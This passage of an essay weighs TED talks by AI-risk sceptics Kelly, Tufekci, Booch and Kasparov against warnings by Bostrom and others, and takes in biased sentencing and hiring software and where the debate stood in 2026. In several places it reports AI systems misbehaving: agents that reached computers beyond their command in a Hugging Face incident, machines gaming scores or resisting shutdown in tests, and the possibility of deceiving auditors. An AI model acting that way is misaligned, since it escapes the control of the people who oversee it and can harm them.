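TED also gave the other side a platform. Kelly and the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci spoke at the same Banff gathering as Harris, and Kasparov spoke at the same conference as Russell. The software engineer Grady Booch spoke at TED@IBM, an event TED ran with his employer. His video was online by 17 February 2017, when Complexity Digest's *Don't fear superintelligent AI* (2017) linked to it.

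| Speaker | Background | Event | Advice to the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Kelly | Writer, co-founder of *Wired* | TEDSummit, June 2016 | Embrace AI in order to steer it |
| Zeynep Tufekci | Sociologist, former programmer | TEDSummit, June 2016 | Audit the systems that already judge people |
| Grady Booch | Software engineer at IBM | TED@IBM | Stop worrying about superintelligence and deal with nearer problems |
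| Garry Kasparov | Former world chess champion | TED2017, April 2017 | Work with intelligent machines, and speed up |

Only Booch answered Bostrom by name. By January 2020, Booch's video had 2.87 million plays, nearly twice as many as Russell's, and Kelly's had 1.74 million. Harris's had more than Booch's and Kelly's combined.

In *How AI can bring on a second Industrial Revolution*, Kelly compared technology to raindrops in a valley. Nobody can predict a drop's path, but it will go down. Similarly, he said, telephones were inevitable but the iPhone was not. He expected AI to become a utility like electricity. Drivers already commanded 250 horsepower at the flick of a switch, he said, and would soon command "250 minds" too. At the time, Google was selling AI at six cents for 100 requests. Kelly thought the next 10,000 start-ups would all follow one formula, "take x and add AI".

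Kelly and Harris agreed that people will keep improving their machines but disagreed about what the machines would become. Harris had used the arrival of aliens to frighten his audience, while Kelly looked forward to "artificial aliens" whose unfamiliar ways of thinking might help people understand dark energy.

Kelly's comparison of AI with electricity suits a program that answers a question and stops. It suits a system that works towards a goal for days much less well because, unlike electricity, such a system can look for ways around obstacles, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Kelly also thought that robots would take the efficient tasks and leave people the wasteful ones, such as science, which depends on repeated failure. But machines can fail far more often than people can. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go by playing against itself, so one of its sides lost every game.

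Booch, in *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, said that he had wanted to build HAL, without the murders, ever since he saw *2001: A Space Odyssey* as a boy. He gave several reasons for calm:

- We teach modern AI systems by example instead of programming them, so they pick up our values along the way.
- "Super knowing is very different than super doing," and a machine could threaten humanity only if it controlled the whole world, as HAL controlled the spaceship.
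- Such a system takes so much training that no lone individual could build one, and we would see it coming.
- If all else fails, we can unplug it.

Booch said Bostrom's argument concerned machines with an insatiable thirst for information, which eventually discover that they have goals contrary to human needs. In Bostrom's own examples, the makers supply the goal at the start and the trouble comes from how they worded it, so Booch's rebuttal misses the argument. Booch also remarked that a superintelligence would have to compete with people for resources, apparently as a reason to think the danger less likely. In Bostrom's example of a computer given a mathematical problem, that competition is what makes the machine dangerous.

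Booch's own project is awkward for his argument. He was working on a mission to Mars, where a signal from Earth takes 13 minutes on average to arrive. The crew would need help sooner in an emergency, so he wanted an AI to run mission control from inside the spacecraft. That would put a machine in charge of a ship whose crew couldn't easily manage without it, and Bostrom had warned in 2015 about machines that people depend on too much to unplug. Philosophy Talk's *Turbo-Charging the Mind* summarises Booch's case and asks whether he is too optimistic.

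The Hugging Face incident supports Booch in one respect, since people did cut the agents off within days. But the agents reached computers that nobody had put under their command, so a machine can do harm in a system without being given control of it.

Booch, like Bostrom, wanted machines to learn our values. Booch said that an AI legal assistant trained on a body of law would absorb the sense of mercy and justice in it. Bostrom thought that such learning could work but, in the passage CSER quoted, said that "it doesn't happen automatically".

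Tufekci had already given the best evidence against Booch on this. In her talk *Machine intelligence makes human morals more important*, she describes software that American courts used to predict which defendants would commit another crime. The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica audited it and found that it was barely better than chance and wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. Tufekci told of an 18-year-old woman who briefly took a child's bike and was scored as high risk, while a man with two armed robbery convictions was not. Two years later, she had not reoffended and he was serving eight years for a new crime.

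Software that learns from examples learns whatever patterns are in them. Tufekci imagined a company that trains hiring software on its most successful employees. The software might learn to reject people who are likely to become depressed, or women likely to become pregnant within a year or two. Nobody could discover this by reading the code, because no variable would be labelled with these risks. When Tufekci raised this with a manager who used such a system, the manager replied that she didn't want to hear another word about it.

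Better data would not solve the whole problem. Suppose that 50 of 100 defendants in one group will reoffend, and 25 of 100 in another. A hypothetical tool, much better than the one ProPublica audited, catches 80 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, and 80 per cent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people and is wrong about 10, which is 20 per cent of the 50 who would not have reoffended. In the second it flags 25 and is wrong about 5, which is under 7 per cent of the 75 who would not have reoffended. People who would not reoffend are three times as likely to be flagged in the first group, although a flag is equally reliable in both. Equalising those error rates while still catching 80 per cent of the reoffenders in each group would make a flag less reliable for one group than for the other. Somebody has to decide which kind of fairness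 matters more, which is what Tufekci meant by questions that have no single right answer.

According to *The deciders* (2016), a report for TED's blog, Zeynep Tufekci allowed that automated hiring systems may be less biased than human managers and may make financial sense, but she objected to handing over decisions to machines that nobody fully understands. In her talk, she compared machine learning to training a "puppy-machine-creature" that people don't really control. Her worry was similar to Bostrom's, though he was discussing very different machines.

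In Amara's *Don't fear intelligent machines. Work with them*, Kasparov recalls playing 32 chess computers at once in 1985 and winning every game. Twelve years later he lost a match to Deep Blue. People had predicted that nobody would care about chess once a machine could win at it, but he said that more people were playing than ever, even though a free phone app could now beat Deep Blue. *Humans must face our fears* (2017), another report for TED's blog, responds admiringly to his conclusion that the advance of machines into skilled professions was "excellent, excellent news".

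Kasparov also told how two American amateurs with three ordinary PCs won a 2005 tournament against grandmasters who had powerful machines. The amateurs were better at coaching their computers. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method beats a strong player with a machine and a worse method. But the tournament was already 12 years old when he cited it, and such a partnership lasts only while the human adds something.

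The popularity of chess is good evidence that people go on enjoying things that machines do better. It is little evidence about whether people can control superintelligent AI, because Deep Blue had no goal outside the board and nobody's livelihood depended on what it did. Bostrom could even have used Kasparov in his talk to illustrate how fast machines improve, since Kasparov went from easily beating 32 computers to losing to one in twelve years.

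Kasparov said that no parent would send a child to school in a self-driving car that was 99 per cent accurate. If that means one bad trip in every hundred, a child who rides twice a day for 180 school days would have three or four bad trips a year. He wanted "a few more crucial decimal places", but about a minute later he said that people couldn't slow down and had to speed up. He didn't discuss what should happen if the machines arrived before they were that reliable.

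### Fear without evidence

Many sceptics thought the talks exploited fears that came from films. Kasparov (2017) wrote in Fortune that anyone who found the new machines ominous had been watching too many Hollywood films about killer robots. In the interview *Garry Kasparov is surprisingly upbeat about our future AI overlords*, he said he saw no sign of machines threatening humanity yet, and that doomsayers were dominating the discussion because "it sells".

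Reassurance about AI sells, as warnings do. Kasparov had a book out in 2017, Kelly based his talk on his bestseller *The Inevitable*, and Booch worked for a company that sold AI. The source of an idea is also weak evidence of whether it is true. Booch took the idea for the machine he wanted to build from a film, but dismissed the same film as a guide to what might go wrong with it.

Before he spoke at TED, Bostrom complained in *A Difficult Topic* (2015) that people were too quick to form opinions about thinking machines, turned complicated new ideas into familiar clichés, and for "some bizarre reason" felt they had to talk about science fiction. He, Harris and Tegmark all told their TED audiences to forget about evil robots.

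The complaint about evidence is stronger, because the speakers relied on imaginary machines and analogies. Bostrom described a machine that makes people grin and Russell a coffee-fetching robot, while Harris used an anthill and Tegmark a rhino. By the time Russell and Tegmark spoke, they could have described the small but real failure of OpenAI's boat-racing program. TED made the impression worse by promoting Harris's video with the words "Scared of superintelligent AI? You should be". Even an admirer of Bostrom's talk feared that presenting superintelligence as inevitable would push listeners into "fantasy-mode".

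Demanding direct evidence of a catastrophe that hasn't happened would rule out every warning about a new kind of disaster. It is fairer to look for the smaller events that ought to come first. If the speakers were right, weaker machines should sometimes pursue a high score in ways their makers didn't want, or resist being switched off in the middle of a task. Researchers have since seen both, mostly in artificial tests. The sceptics' predictions should be held to the same standard, but Booch supported his claim that a superintelligence would never command the world with the assertion that "it ain't gonna happen".

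Kasparov saw no way for machines to transfer what they learn in a closed system, such as a game, to the open-ended world, and he thought this would remain a human job. His interviewer replied that people are turning the world into closed systems anyway, with smart homes, smart cities and devices that monitor their health. By 2026 machines had also become more capable outside closed systems, since language models trained largely on text could write software, prove theorems and break into a company's servers.

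### Who was qualified to speak

In his tweet about running code, Etzioni made a common complaint, that people who had never built an AI system were telling those who had built one what would happen. Russell was the only professional AI researcher among the four speakers.

Expertise matters most when listeners cannot check a claim themselves. They could not check Harris's claim that machines could think a million times faster than people, but his ant comparison required no specialist knowledge.

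The main argument can't be dismissed over the speakers' credentials, because Russell, an AI researcher, made it too. Judging by credentials would also rule out most of the people who answered the talks on stage. Kelly is a writer, Kasparov is a chess player, and Booch made his name in software engineering before he moved to AI. Kelly told his audience that there were "no AI experts" compared with what people would know in 20 years.

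Researchers who can build an AI system don't necessarily know how it will affect the world, because forecasting takes other skills. The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016, for example, were much too cautious in their forecasts about mathematics. Economists and political scientists are at least as qualified to answer the questions about inequality and war. Tufekci's case shows what an outsider can contribute. She had been a programmer, but she found the trouble with hiring software by asking a manager, as a sociologist would, what it might be doing.

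Bostrom had the opposite complaint, that many senior intellectuals gave their views on superintelligence without knowing the recent work on it. This was a fair criticism of Booch, who summarised Bostrom's book incorrectly, but less fair of Etzioni, who quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence in his poll.

### Present harms

Booch called worry about superintelligence "a dangerous distraction" from problems that people must deal with now. He listed education, health care, the falling need for human labour and using computers "to help take us to the stars".

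Tufekci's talk provides examples that support the objection, though she never called Harris's subject a distraction. In August 2014, news of the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, filled her unfiltered Twitter feed but did not appear on Facebook. When she turned off Facebook's ranking algorithm, she found that her friends had been discussing the protests. That week the algorithm favoured videos of people tipping ice water over themselves for charity, which were easier to "like". She also mentioned the crash of May 2010, when automatic selling on Wall Street wiped out a trillion dollars of value in 36 minutes. None of this required a machine cleverer than a person, and the people harmed needed help well before 2040.

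The objection is about attention and money, so it can be true even if superintelligence is a real danger. The argument about money was weak when the talks were new, because safety research was still a very small field. The argument about attention is harder to judge, but the Banff programme included both Harris and Tufekci. The speakers also addressed present problems. Tegmark and Harris both talked about inequality, and Russell campaigned against weapons that companies could already build.

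The two sets of problems also overlap. Facebook built a system to get likes, shares and comments, which are easy to count, when its users needed news that mattered to them. This is the King Midas problem with the damage spread thinly over very many people. Tufekci called for audits, transparency and accountability. A regulator would need much the same things to deal with a more capable machine. But she warned that audits don't solve everything, and they would be even less useful against a machine that could deceive its auditors.

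The interests sometimes require different laws. A law against biased sentencing software would not stop a company from training a dangerous model, and a moratorium on superintelligence would leave the hiring software in use. A government that can pass only one bill has to choose, and Booch and Tufekci had good reason to fear that it would address the more spectacular danger.

### Positions in 2026

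Of the well-known sceptics, LeCun has most clearly kept his position. He and Bostrom now agree that machines can surpass people, but disagree about whether people would stay in charge. Etzioni changed his position somewhat when he went from arguing that superintelligence was far off to looking for warning signs.

Researchers as a group have changed their minds about timing more than any one sceptic has. Between 2016 and 2024, their combined forecast for when machines will do every task better than people moved almost 20 years closer. They still disagree about what would follow. The academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed doubted explosive growth more than people at the leading companies did. People at those companies see the newest systems first, but they also have the most to gain from believing in them.
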